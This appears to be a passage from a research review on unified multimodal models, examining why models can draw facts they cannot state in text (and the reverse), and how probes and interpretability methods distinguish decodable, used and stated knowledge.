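If a model that learned about yellow only by drawing yellow objects answers questions about the colour better than a model never trained on it, some of what it learned by drawing has carried over to its text. Han and colleagues used 100 drawing prompts and 100 questions for each concept.

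Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction, and spatial relations and size transferred only from understanding to drawing. Counting transferred in both directions, though learning to draw improved the understanding of it only slightly. The researchers fixed the random seed for every experiment, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. With 100 questions, the small improvement in counting could also be due to chance.

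Every question in this experiment came with a picture, so it tested recognition rather than memory. Its result therefore doesn't contradict SenseNova-U1's success with badge shapes. SenseNova-U1 could already recognise a triangle and had to recall which badge was triangular, while the models in this experiment had to recognise a shape they had only ever drawn.

A lack of vocabulary may also explain part of the failure. To remove yellow from the understanding data, the researchers deleted every caption, question and answer that mentioned it. The word still appeared in drawing prompts, but the model had no practice using it to describe these scenes. It might have represented yellow without being able to produce the word.

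However, the models had learned something useful by drawing. Han and colleagues took the models that had failed on a colour or shape and trained them for another 2,000 steps with the missing concept included. Models that had previously drawn the concept learned to answer questions about it faster than models that had not been trained on it before, and their accuracy, averaged over the extra training, was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Learning to understand a colour first gave almost no advantage in learning to draw it.

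It is less clear that drawing itself caused the head start. The comparison model had never seen a yellow object, so the model that learned to draw might have benefited just from seeing yellow in its training pictures. Training a model on the same pictures without teaching it to draw them would separate the two explanations.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) test the vocabulary explanation more directly in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*. They gave invented names to 56 three-dimensional objects and trained BAGEL either to draw an object from its name or to name it from a picture. They then tested BAGEL on the other task.

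After learning only to draw the objects, BAGEL picked the right name for a picture from four listed in the prompt 60% of the time, up from 25% before training. But when Qiu and colleagues removed the list and checked which of eight names had the highest probability of following "This is a", the model was right 14% of the time, the same as before training and about what guessing would give. After learning only to name the objects, it chose the right name 94% of the time without a list. It also drew them much better than before training, though not as well as after training on drawing.

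Drawing had therefore taught BAGEL to connect the names with the objects, but BAGEL could use that connection only when it was given the names. This makes multiple-choice questions an unreliable measure of what a model can say. Aerni and colleagues used such questions and still found scores close to chance, so their models may have lacked even this weaker ability. But the tests are not directly comparable, because Aerni and colleagues did not show the models a picture.

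### Does sharing more of the network help?

Unified models differ in how much of the network they use for both understanding and generation, which could explain why knowledge transfers between the two tasks in some models but not others. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, tested whether training a skill such as counting on one task improves the same skill on the other. They found consistent transfer in models that use one transformer and one visual encoder for both tasks, and little or none in loosely joined models.

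Kang and colleagues improved a model's drawing by training it to count objects in existing pictures. They did this because training a model directly to draw the right number of objects can make its pictures look worse. The same approach worked for spatial relations and for text in pictures. These results support transfer from understanding to drawing, which also worked better than the reverse in the experiments with simple objects. Kang's results concern general skills, so they don't show that a model with a shared network could state a jersey number it had learned to draw.

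The amount of sharing is also a poor guide on its own. Qiu and colleagues measured how much of each model's main network both tasks use, and found 50% in BAGEL and 87% in Janus-Pro, one of the model families that Aerni and colleagues studied. They then compared how much each model gained from training on the other task with how much it gained from direct training:

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{A_{\text{cross}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

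Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before training, $A_{\text{direct}}$ its accuracy after training on the task itself, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ its accuracy after training only on the other task. If these were 25%, 95% and 60%, the rate would be 0.5.

BAGEL's transfer rate was 0.54 from drawing to understanding and 0.92 from understanding to drawing. Janus-Pro's rates were 0.29 and 0.47. BAGEL transferred more in both directions, although it shares less of its network. The drawing-to-understanding tests listed the names, so they measure matching rather than the ability to produce a name.

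The results don't necessarily conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding. Neither BAGEL nor Janus-Pro uses a single visual encoder for both tasks, so neither meets their second condition. The two models also differ in size and in how they generate images, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to sharing.

The effect of architecture is also hard to isolate in the jersey study. After training on pictures alone, SenseNova-U1, which has no separately trained image encoder, did best in text, and BAGEL, which has separate branches, did worst. This fits the idea that closer integration helps, but BAGEL also drew the fewest facts correctly, so it had less knowledge to transfer. Li and colleagues leave isolating the effect to future work.

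### Facts that start in text

If text and drawing are separate enough that a model can't describe what it draws, it might also fail to draw what it learns in text. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing facts that models had already learned. Existing methods can make such a change by adjusting a small part of a language model, so that its text describes apples as blue, for example. Gao and colleagues applied three of these methods to three unified models, then prompted the models for pictures without mentioning the new fact. If the change fully carried over to image generation, a model prompted for an apple should draw a blue one.

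The UniKE test set contains 964 changes to visible attributes such as colour, shape and material, and 2,007 changes to relations such as a person's occupation or a building's location. A vision-language model judged the pictures. The table shows the results for PMET, the editing method with the best score for pictures.

| | Ovis-U1 | BLIP3o-4B | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the edited sentence correctly | 72.2% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
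| Draws the new fact | 9.7% | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| States the new fact when asked to reason first | 53.6% | 53.2% | 52.0% |
| Draws it after reasoning | 28.3% | 19.3% | 16.0% |

Gao and colleagues summarise the gap as about 92% in text against 18.5% in pictures, but those figures come from different models and editing methods, and the 92% covers only relations. The combination of model and method that did best in pictures scored 76.3% in text.

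Even that overstates how well the models had learned the new facts in text. A model counted as correct if it produced just the first token of the new answer after the exact sentence the researchers had edited. When the researchers put the same attribute in a more realistic setting, text success fell by about 70%. When asked to reason about the subject in their own words, the models stated the new fact only about half the time. It is not surprising that a fact a model rarely uses in text also rarely appears in its pictures.

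Some facts are also hard to draw. A picture of a building doesn't usually show who designed it, and the models did badly at drawing changes to a work's creator even when they stated them correctly in text. But the gap between text and images was also large for colours and materials, which are easy to see in a picture.

All three models use a language model to process the prompt and a separate diffusion network to draw the picture, and the researchers edited only the language model. The diffusion network may have learned from its own training that apples are red, and a small change in how the language model processes the word "apple" might not be enough to override this. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* similarly reports that several unified models had difficulty using new facts in pictures after the facts were taught to their understanding part.

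Writing the fact down first made the pictures more accurate for all three models, much as drawing first made the text answers more accurate in the jersey study. The improvement ranged from less than one percentage point for BLIP3o-4B to almost 19 for Ovis-U1. Once the model has written that apples are blue, the diffusion network receives "blue" as part of its instructions and no longer depends on the edit. The network can still fail to follow those instructions. Ovis-U1 stated 53.6% of the new facts but drew only 28.3%.

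## Why do drawing and describing come apart?

Unified models can also answer a question correctly in text and then draw the answer wrongly. A general weakness at putting things into words would not cause this. An explanation of the jersey numbers and film posters should therefore also account for this opposite failure, or show that it has a different cause.

### Right in text, wrong in the picture

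In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced GapEval, a test of 646 questions that a model can each answer in text or with a picture. In one picture prompt, for example, the model has to produce a photo of the person who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* without being told his name.

The questions fall into four groups. World knowledge covers topics such as animals, landmarks and literature. In the counting questions, the model is given a picture of, for example, three ducks and two birds, and has to swap the two numbers. In the instruction-following questions, the model either edits a picture or describes how the edited picture would look. The reasoning questions include exam problems, diagrams and physical situations. The researchers sampled ten answers per question in each form, and GPT-5-mini marked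 them against reference answers. Its marks matched those of human markers on 92% of a sample of 200.

Each pair in the table gives the percentage correct in text, then the percentage correct in pictures.

| Questions | BAGEL | OmniGen2 | Show-o2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2 / 58.5 | 86.2 / 35.5 | 86.3 / 55.8 | 94.6 / 62.6 |
| Counting | 17.0 / 8.4 | 9.3 / 3.5 | 16.2 / 15.2 | 19.0 / 1.0 |
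| Instruction following | 59.2 / 75.7 | 9.6 / 55.6 | 70.2 / 33.0 | 73.4 / 77.7 |
| Reasoning | 35.7 / 5.4 | 17.2 / 4.4 | 22.4 / 3.6 | 61.3 / 30.5 |

All 11 unified models in the study did better in text than in pictures on world knowledge and reasoning, but three did better in pictures on instruction following. Models are often trained to edit pictures but rarely to describe an edit that nobody has made, so training may matter more here than whether the answer is a picture or text.

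Success in one form was also a poor guide to success in the other. If BAGEL's text and picture answers on world knowledge were unrelated, it would get both right on 0.882 × 0.585, or 51.6%, of the questions. It actually got both right on 52.2%, and its two scores made anything from 46.7% to 58.5% possible. Nine of the 11 models came within two percentage points of the figure for unrelated answers. The overlap had little room to vary for models with text scores around 95%, but it had more for BAGEL. The two exceptions, EMU3.5 and UniPic2, got both right more often than they would if their answers were unrelated.

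Wang and colleagues summarise each model with a Gap Score, which is harder to interpret than the percentages. They estimate an ability for text and another for pictures, and convert the difference $\Delta\theta$ into

$$G = \frac{|\Delta\theta|}{1 + |\Delta\theta|}$$

They then adjust $G$ using $f$, the share of questions a model got wrong in both forms, and $s$, the share it got right in both:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\tilde{G}) = \mathrm{logit}(G) + 2f - 2s$$

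where $\mathrm{logit}(G)$ is the logarithm of $G/(1-G)$. Suppose a model has a $G$ of 0.5, gets both answers wrong on 80% of the questions and gets both right on 2%. The adjustment raises its score from 0.5 to 0.83, so failing at everything makes the gap look larger. On the counting questions, EMU3.5 was right 3% of the time in text and never in pictures, yet its Gap Score was 93 out of 100. The absolute value also hides which form the model was better at.

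### Is it a lack of drawing skill?

A model may give the right answer in text, two ducks and three birds, and still be unable to draw exactly that many. Pure image generators also have trouble with counting. FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image scored 0% and 1% on GapEval's counting questions, although their scores on its world knowledge questions, 57.1% and 57.8%, were almost the same as BAGEL's. Much of the shortfall in pictures may therefore be an ordinary limit of image generators, with no special connection to what the model can express in text.

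*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is by a different team from the jersey study. It covered 300 animals, plants and places, and compared prompts that named the thing to be drawn with prompts that described it indirectly. For instance, one prompt described *Charging Bull* as the sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that now stands near New York's stock exchange. The models drew worse pictures when they had to work out what a description referred to. BAGEL's drawing score rose from 0.295 to 0.341 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Better drawing skill would not explain either difference, so some of the failure comes from not using knowledge while drawing.

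GIR-Bench also has a recognition test, in which the unified models identified the same things in photographs with 87.4% to 97.4% accuracy. Their drawing scores ranged from 0.198 to 0.689, but the two sets of numbers are not comparable, because the drawing score measures similarity to reference photographs. A good drawing of the right animal in an unusual pose could score well below 1. Recognising a photograph is also easier than recalling a name from a description, so the test doesn't show that the models could have written the right name when given the description.

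In *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drawing skill separately. They took 2,164 questions from nine text-only datasets and had models answer each one first in text, then by producing a picture of the answer written in white on black. As a control, they gave the models the correct answers to copy into a picture. A vision-language model scored the results, and the table shows its correctness scores out of 100.

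| | Answer in text | Answer written in a picture | Given words copied into a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 77.0 | 0.2 | 11.3 |
| UniLIP | 84.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Janus-Pro | 56.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-Image | – | 6.5 | 48.4 |

The unified models scored much lower when they answered in pictures than in text, but most of them could hardly write text in a picture even when they were given the text. Janus-Pro's failure to write its answers in pictures therefore shows only that it can't write in pictures. Jiang and colleagues argue that drawing skill is not the main problem, because a model's score on a question barely correlated with its score on copying that question's answer. That argument is weak because nearly every score was zero, so the scores varied too little to correlate with anything.

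BAGEL and Qwen-Image provide better evidence for the same conclusion. If BAGEL drew its own answers as reliably as it copied given ones, it would score roughly 0.77 × 11.3, or 8.7, instead of 0.2. Qwen-Image copies words fairly well but rarely writes the right answer, although the researchers did not test whether its language model knew the answers. They also found pictures in which a model had copied out the question. A generator learns to depict whatever its prompt mentions, so it may treat a question as something to draw.

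### Can a model's judgement improve its drawing?

If a model can recognise the drawing mistakes it would make itself, its own judgement might help it draw better. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on BAGEL in *UniCorn*. They call the failure to draw what a model understands "conduction aphasia", after a disorder in which people understand language but have trouble repeating it. The term is easy to confuse with Aerni and colleagues' "modal aphasia", which is the opposite failure.

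In UniCorn, BAGEL plays three roles. It writes 5,000 varied prompts, draws eight pictures for each, and then rates every picture from 0 to 10 with its reasons. The researchers turn the results into four kinds of training example:

1. drawing the best picture from its prompt;
2. recovering the prompt from the best picture;
3. rating a picture;
4. turning a poor picture into the best one for the same prompt.

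The training took about seven hours on eight GPUs and used no outside pictures or labels. BAGEL's drawing scores rose by 4.0 points on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, and by 5.0 on WISE, which tests world knowledge. Han and colleagues also built a test called UniCycle, in which a model draws a picture from a prompt and then answers questions about it. According to The Decoder's *Chinese researchers diagnose AI image models with aphasia-like disorder, develop self-healing framework*, BAGEL's UniCycle score rose by almost ten points, to 46.5. A wrong answer on UniCycle can come from a bad drawing or from misreading a good one, so this score alone doesn't show whether BAGEL improved at drawing, at reading pictures, or at both.

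BAGEL judged pictures well enough to be useful, but facts may not have moved from its text side to its drawing. If a model draws a scene correctly 30% of the time, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight attempts will be right. If the model can pick out a correct attempt, training on it makes correct pictures more common. This works only for scenes that the model can already draw occasionally, so it would not teach a model to draw something it knew only from text. The Decoder reports that replacing BAGEL with a much larger model as the judge barely improved the results, which suggests that BAGEL's ability to judge was not what limited them.

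### Two encodings of the same picture

Many unified models convert pictures into vectors in two ways. To answer questions, they often use an encoder trained to match pictures with text. To generate pictures, they use one that keeps enough detail to rebuild the picture. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of representation in six models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro.

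They used 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small respect: an object, an attribute such as colour, the number of things, or how things were arranged. The comparison worked as follows:

1. Encode both pictures and arrange the vectors in a 16 by 16 grid.
2. In each cell, calculate 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The result is 0 if they point in the same direction.
3. Average this over every block of 2 by 2 cells and keep the largest average, $\rho_{\text{edit}}$.
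4. Do the same with the original picture and a control picture to get $\rho_{\text{control}}$.

The control picture allows for the fact that an encoder may react to any change in the pixels. The researchers took the region that the edit had changed and altered it in a way that left the objects alone, for instance by blurring or brightening it. They scaled the alteration so that the colour values in the region changed by the same amount as in the edit, measured by the root mean square. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the corrected sensitivity is

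$$C = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{edit}}}{\rho_{\text{control}}}$$

An encoder that reacts equally to both has a sensitivity of 0. One that reacts twice as strongly to the edit has a sensitivity of 0.69.

For changes of attribute in BAGEL, the average was 0.764 on the generation side and 0.297 on the understanding side. The generation side therefore typically reacted 2.1 times as strongly to the edit as to the control, and the understanding side 1.3 times. The generation side was more sensitive in all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of change, by between 0.089 and 1.095. Ru and colleagues also found that, on average, only the generation side reacted more than twice as strongly to the edit as to the control in 28.2% of pairs, and only the understanding side did in 2.5%.

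An encoder can react when a mug changes from red to blue even if nothing in the model can use either colour, so sensitivity alone does not show knowledge. An edge detector might also do well on this test, because replacing a cup with a bowl creates new edges and dimming the cup does not. The researchers generated several control pictures for each pair and kept the one that looked most like the original, but they did not choose the edits this way. This probably makes the edits look more important than they are, perhaps more so for one encoder than the other.

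The generation-side representation in this study also differs from what the model computes while drawing. In BAGEL, for example, it is the autoencoder's compressed version of the picture, before the network that draws has processed it. The models were given the pictures, so the results are not direct evidence about recalling Halsey Welson's hair or the sword on a film poster.

Ru and colleagues tested whether the extra detail was useful by feeding it to the part of the model that answers questions. Their method, GAFU, compresses the generation-side representation into 256 vectors. As the model processes text, every layer can use whichever of these vectors are relevant to the question. During training, they sometimes supplied vectors from the wrong picture and rewarded the model for doing better with the right ones. The table gives average scores over five tests of detailed visual understanding.

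| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with GAFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 49.67 | 53.60 | 59.58 |
| Janus-Pro | 36.97 | 44.92 | 48.48 |
| Lance | 34.66 | 41.43 | 45.30 |

GAFU beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions by 3.56 to 5.98 points on average, and it scored higher for every model on every test. But it also added new layers and a compression network trained on a million more pictures, so the generation-side detail may not explain all of the improvement. A fairer baseline would send a second copy of the understanding-side vectors through the same new layers.

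Access to the detail was not always enough, because the text side evidently also had to learn how to use it. When the researchers removed the wrong-picture training from BAGEL and trained it only on correct answers, it still beat ordinary fine-tuning on two of three tests. On the third, MMVP, it scored 65.3, compared with 74.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

These results are most relevant to models that misreport a picture they are given, but they might also help explain failures of recall. When a model learns to draw a jersey, its target is typically the training picture in the encoding used for generation. The model could therefore learn the jersey's number in a form that its text side was never trained to read.

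### Do text and pictures follow different patterns inside the model?

Yang, Kong and Rao (2026), in *Pseudo-Unification*, looked at the activations of ten unified models for a more general difference between writing and drawing. They measured how varied the vectors in a prompt or response are. They put the similarity of every pair of vectors in a matrix $K$, divide it by the sum of its diagonal to get $A$, and calculate

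$$H(K) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\left(\mathrm{tr}(A^\alpha)\right), \qquad \alpha = 1.01$$

This is a form of entropy. It is 0 if all the vectors are identical and $\log 4$ if there are four very different vectors. To measure how much a response adds, the researchers calculate the entropy of the prompt and response together and subtract the entropy of the prompt. If the prompt has four very different vectors, a response that repeats them adds $\log 4 - \log 4 = 0$, while a response with four new ones adds $\log 8 - \log 4 = \log 2$.

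In nearly all the models, writing added more entropy than drawing did. Yang and colleagues describe the text as creative and the pictures as faithful, and argue that writing and drawing share parameters but not a way of responding. They also found that the models process text prompts and picture prompts differently from the first layers on. Harmon was the exception. Its figures for writing and drawing converged in the last layers, which the researchers attribute to its training. Harmon learns to fill in missing parts of a picture from the visible parts, much as a language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In one example, Harmon used the idea of the American flag in both its text and its picture, while the much larger BAGEL mentioned the flag in its text but did not draw it.

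The measure is too coarse to explain why a particular fact is missing. It depends on how many vectors a response has, which makes it hard to compare a paragraph with a picture. In the invented example, twelve new vectors would add $\log 4$ instead of $\log 2$. The measure also doesn't account for what the vectors represent, and calling them "creative" because they differ from the prompt's is an overstatement.

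Aerni and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for this account. Of the ten models, Harmon has the most similar patterns for text and pictures, yet it could barely describe the people it had learned to draw. Similar entropy may help a model use its knowledge when it draws, as the flag example suggests, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can describe what it has learned from pictures.

### Damage from narrow fine-tuning

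Researchers often teach a model new facts by training it briefly on a narrow set of examples, and this can damage its other abilities. If this damage caused the gap between drawing and describing, a model that learned to draw invented people should get worse at answering questions in general, and models without this training should have no gap.

Training a model only on understanding or only on generation can severely damage the other ability. Wang and colleagues found that BAGEL could no longer generate pictures after training on understanding alone, so they had to mix in its standard training data. The Decoder reports that BAGEL's understanding collapsed when Han and colleagues trained it only on generation. Researchers who don't check for such damage could easily mistake a broken model for one that can't recall a fact.

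Damage from fine-tuning may have enlarged some of the gaps between drawing and describing, but it can't account for all of them. Janus-Pro and Harmon scored slightly higher on a general knowledge test after learning to draw the portraits, and the jersey study mixed unrelated text questions into its training. ChatGPT-5 had no special training on film posters, and GapEval tested released models without fine-tuning them.

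### Separate encoders and pathways

A model with separate parts for drawing and answering could store a fact in one part where the other can't access it. This would explain both failures, and it is almost certainly the right explanation for some systems, such as Qwen-Image, whose frozen language model can't access anything its diffusion network learns. The differences Ru and colleagues found between the two encodings also make this explanation plausible for models whose parts are more closely joined.

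If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink as a model shares more of its network, but the evidence is mixed. Skills such as counting transferred best in models with one transformer and one visual encoder, but Janus-Pro showed less transfer than BAGEL despite sharing more of its network. The type of design also doesn't predict the results well on GapEval or GIR-Bench. On GapEval, UniWorld-V1 drew 92.7% of the world-knowledge answers correctly and OmniGen2 only 35.5%, although both attach a diffusion network to a language model. On GIR-Bench, those two and the more closely integrated BAGEL all scored between 0.29 and 0.31.

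Separate storage also can't explain the portraits. Aerni and colleagues trained only the backbone, which produces both the text and the representations for the pictures, yet the gap between drawing and describing still appeared. The two tasks can still use different parameters within a shared network, but then the gap comes from what the network learned in training rather than from how it was designed.

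### Training in one direction

Language models sometimes learn a fact in only one direction. A model trained on sentences such as "Orla Venn composed *The Tin Harbour*" may be able to say what Orla Venn composed but not who composed *The Tin Harbour*. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2024. Aerni and colleagues regard modal aphasia as a different failure with a similar cause. Training gives a model many examples of going from a film's title to its poster but few of going from the title to a description of the poster.

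The comparison is not exact, because in the reversal curse the question starts from the other end of the fact, while with the posters the model starts from the title both times and only the form of the answer changes. Naming an object after learning to draw it is closer to the reversal curse. After Qiu and colleagues trained BAGEL to draw objects from invented names, it named pictures of those objects no better than chance unless the prompt listed the possible names.

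If the direction of training matters, models should improve mainly at the task they practise. Wang and colleagues tested this with Show-o, OmniGen2 and BAGEL. In one experiment, they taught the models about things the models could neither recognise nor draw. In another, they swapped the names of about 50 pairs of familiar objects, such as a camera and a microwave. Some models learned to name pictures with the new names, and others learned to draw from them.

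With swapped names, training on one task greatly improved that task and left the other nearly unchanged. Learning about new things transferred a little better. The swaps were a hard test because, on the untrained task, the model still had all its old knowledge of what a microwave looks like. But transfer failed in both directions, as this explanation predicts. Show-o learned most of the swapped names for pictures in only a few thousand steps, while its drawing took much longer to catch up. A text advantage could therefore depend partly on when training stops.

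Some results don't fit a strict version of this account, in which a model can do with a fact only what it has practised doing with that fact. BAGEL drew Qiu and colleagues' objects much better after learning only to name them. In the jersey study, written practice with half the badges helped SenseNova-U1 state the shapes of the other half, which it had seen only in pictures. The shapes must have been available to its text side in some form, and the practice taught it to use them.

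### A link from the name to the picture but not to the word

This suggests that when a model learns to draw Dulmark's jersey, training strengthens the connections from "Dulmark" to a picture with a 31 on it, but doesn't reward a connection from "Dulmark" to the word "31". The model can produce both the name and the number, but it can connect them only by drawing.

If so, drawing the jersey and then reading it should help, as it did for SenseNova-U1 and GLM-Omni. Training that includes drawing as part of an answer should also help, because it gives the model practice at going from the name to the picture and then to the word. This worked well for GLM-Omni, but only when the training covered both pictures and text.

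The opposite failure can have the same cause. A model may have learned to connect a description of *Charging Bull* with its name in text, and the name with a picture, without learning to take both steps when given a drawing prompt. Writing out the reasoning helps because it puts the missing name into the prompt. Poor drawing skill is a separate problem that probably causes most failures in counting and in writing text in pictures.

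A missing link fits more of the results than separate encoders or fine-tuning damage does, and one-directional training is a plausible reason for it. But this explanation nearly restates what the experiments found. It leaves open whether "Dulmark" in a text question calls up nothing about the jersey or calls up the number in a form that the model can't turn into words. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the shared network's activations while it processes the question. If the probe could recover numbers such as 31 for players it had not been trained on, the model would have the number and lack only the final step of putting it into words.

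## What does the gap imply for asking a model what it knows?

Whether a model has the number on Dulmark's jersey depends on what counts as having it. A probe might recover 31 from the model's activations, the model might draw the jersey with a 31, or it might write "31" when asked. Researchers have treated all three as evidence of what a model knows, but success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

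### Decodable, used and stated

Content is *decodable* if an outsider can recover it from a model's activations, even if the model doesn't use it. In Stable Diffusion's later denoising steps, for example, a probe could still recover the main object's position, but editing the activations at those steps could not effectively move the object.

A model *uses* content if that content affects its output. SenseNova-U1 must have used the jersey numbers it drew correctly, but it produced none of them in text. A correct drawing therefore doesn't show that a model can describe in text what it drew.

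Content is *stated* if the model puts it into words correctly more often than it would by guessing. A model that can state something may still be unable to use it in other ways. Gao and colleagues edited language models to complete sentences with new facts, such as apples being blue, but the image generators attached to those models rarely produced images that matched them.

### Which of them is knowledge?

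Researchers disagree about which of these counts as knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that the field has no clear definition of knowledge for language models. Researchers first credited a model with knowing a fact if it could fill in the missing word of a sentence, and later if it answered a direct question. By that standard, SenseNova-U1 knows no jersey numbers. Li and colleagues still call the numbers visual knowledge and treat access through language as separate.

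Decodability is the weakest basis for saying that a model knows something. A probe can partly predict a picture's content from the starting noise alone, even though noise doesn't know anything. The result also depends on the probe, so a more powerful one would make the same model seem to know more.

Being able to use information is a better reason to say that a model knows it. People say that a carpenter knows how to cut a dovetail joint even if she can't explain it, and a model that draws the right jersey number when given only a player's name has plainly retained something it learned. But knowing how to draw a jersey is different from knowing that its number is 31. Someone who knows the number can say whether it is odd, or whether it is higher than a teammate's. If SenseNova-U1 can only reproduce the number in a picture, what it has learned is closer to a skill than to knowledge of a fact.

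The argument is about how flexibly a model can use what it knows, even though it seems to make the ability to state something the right standard. A model could recite a memorised sentence and still fail every question that depends on it. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their measure, since knowing that Paris is the capital of France may also require knowing that Paris is in France, which they don't test.

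Most practical questions can be answered without deciding whether the model knows the number. Saying "it draws the number but can't state it" is more precise than saying "it knows" or "it doesn't know", and lets a user know what to expect.

### Hidden knowledge in text-only models

Text-only models raise the same question in a simpler form. Gekhman and colleagues asked whether such a model can contain a fact it fails to express. A single answer is a poor test because it can change with the wording of the question or with how the model samples its words, so the researchers measured how a model scores many possible answers.

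For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. A scoring method $S$ uses the model to give each answer a number. Knowledge of the fact, relative to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

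The full definition of $K$ averages this over different wordings of the question. $K$ is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and about 0.5 when the scores are random.

*External* methods may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while *internal* methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of $n$ facts if an internal method $T$ beats every method in the set $E$ of external ones by a margin $\Delta$:

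$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) > \max_{S \in E}\left\{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S)\right\} + \Delta$$

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability that Gemma 2 would write each answer ranked only three pairs correctly, so $K_q$ was 0.375. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" ranked five pairs correctly. A linear probe on the activations ranked all eight correctly, which is a perfect score because $K_q$ depends only on the order of the answers. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%, so it would have rejected both if it had judged them one at a time.

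Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe, which they trained on separate questions, beat all three external methods for every model and every kind of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

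This is good evidence that a model's usual answers understate what its activations contain. It is weaker evidence that no question would bring the content out, because the definition covers every possible external method and the experiment tried only three. The probe also learned from labelled examples, which the external methods did not have. Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than the other two external methods in every case, so a better way of asking might close more of the gap.

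Some of the difficulty lies in producing the correct answer at all. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When correct answers missing from the samples were added by hand, accuracy reached 32.0%.

### Content that a language model can report

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described what distinguishes the content that a language model can report. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the words the model writes, now or later. In any single text this depends heavily on context, so they average over 1,000 texts:

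$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector for the same token or a later one. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into scores for words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation that points strongly along the "Spanish" direction tends, across many contexts, to make the model output "Spanish" at some point. The researchers call the combinations of a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, *J-space*.

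Researchers tested the directions for "Spanish" and "French" by swapping an activation's values along them. Suppose an activation is (3, 0.5, 7), where the first number measures "Spanish", the second measures "French" and the third stands for everything else. The swap turns it into (0.5, 3, 7). After this swap, a model given a Spanish passage answered that it was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The activations must therefore contain the language in more than one form, with different forms controlling the model's answers about the language and the language it writes in.

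Line length gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. The same swap then changed its answer to 65.

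Gurnee and colleagues also split the representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. In one test, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. The method partly guarantees this result, because it selects directions by their effect on words. The findings on reasoning are more informative. When a question needed an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying an animal before giving its number of legs, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the rest. For this kind of reasoning, a model therefore relies mainly on representations it can report.

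Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. He describes this work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). But the lens has directions only for single tokens, so a concept without a short name may not show up clearly even if the model represents it.

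### What carries over to image models

Both studies tested models that write but don't draw, and found that content can be decoded or used without being stated. The gap therefore doesn't require a separate image generator. The studies don't show that the jersey numbers have the same explanation.

"Hidden knowledge" is in one respect the wrong name for the jersey numbers, because anyone can see them in the pictures. Gekhman and colleagues compare a model's outputs with its activations, while the gap in a unified model is between two kinds of output. Their measure, $K_q$, could still help. A researcher could ask for Dulmark's number and have the model score every number from 0 to 99. If 31 came fifth, it would score higher than 95 of the 99 wrong numbers, so $K_q$ would be 0.96 even though the model's written answer was wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would miss this partial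 knowledge.

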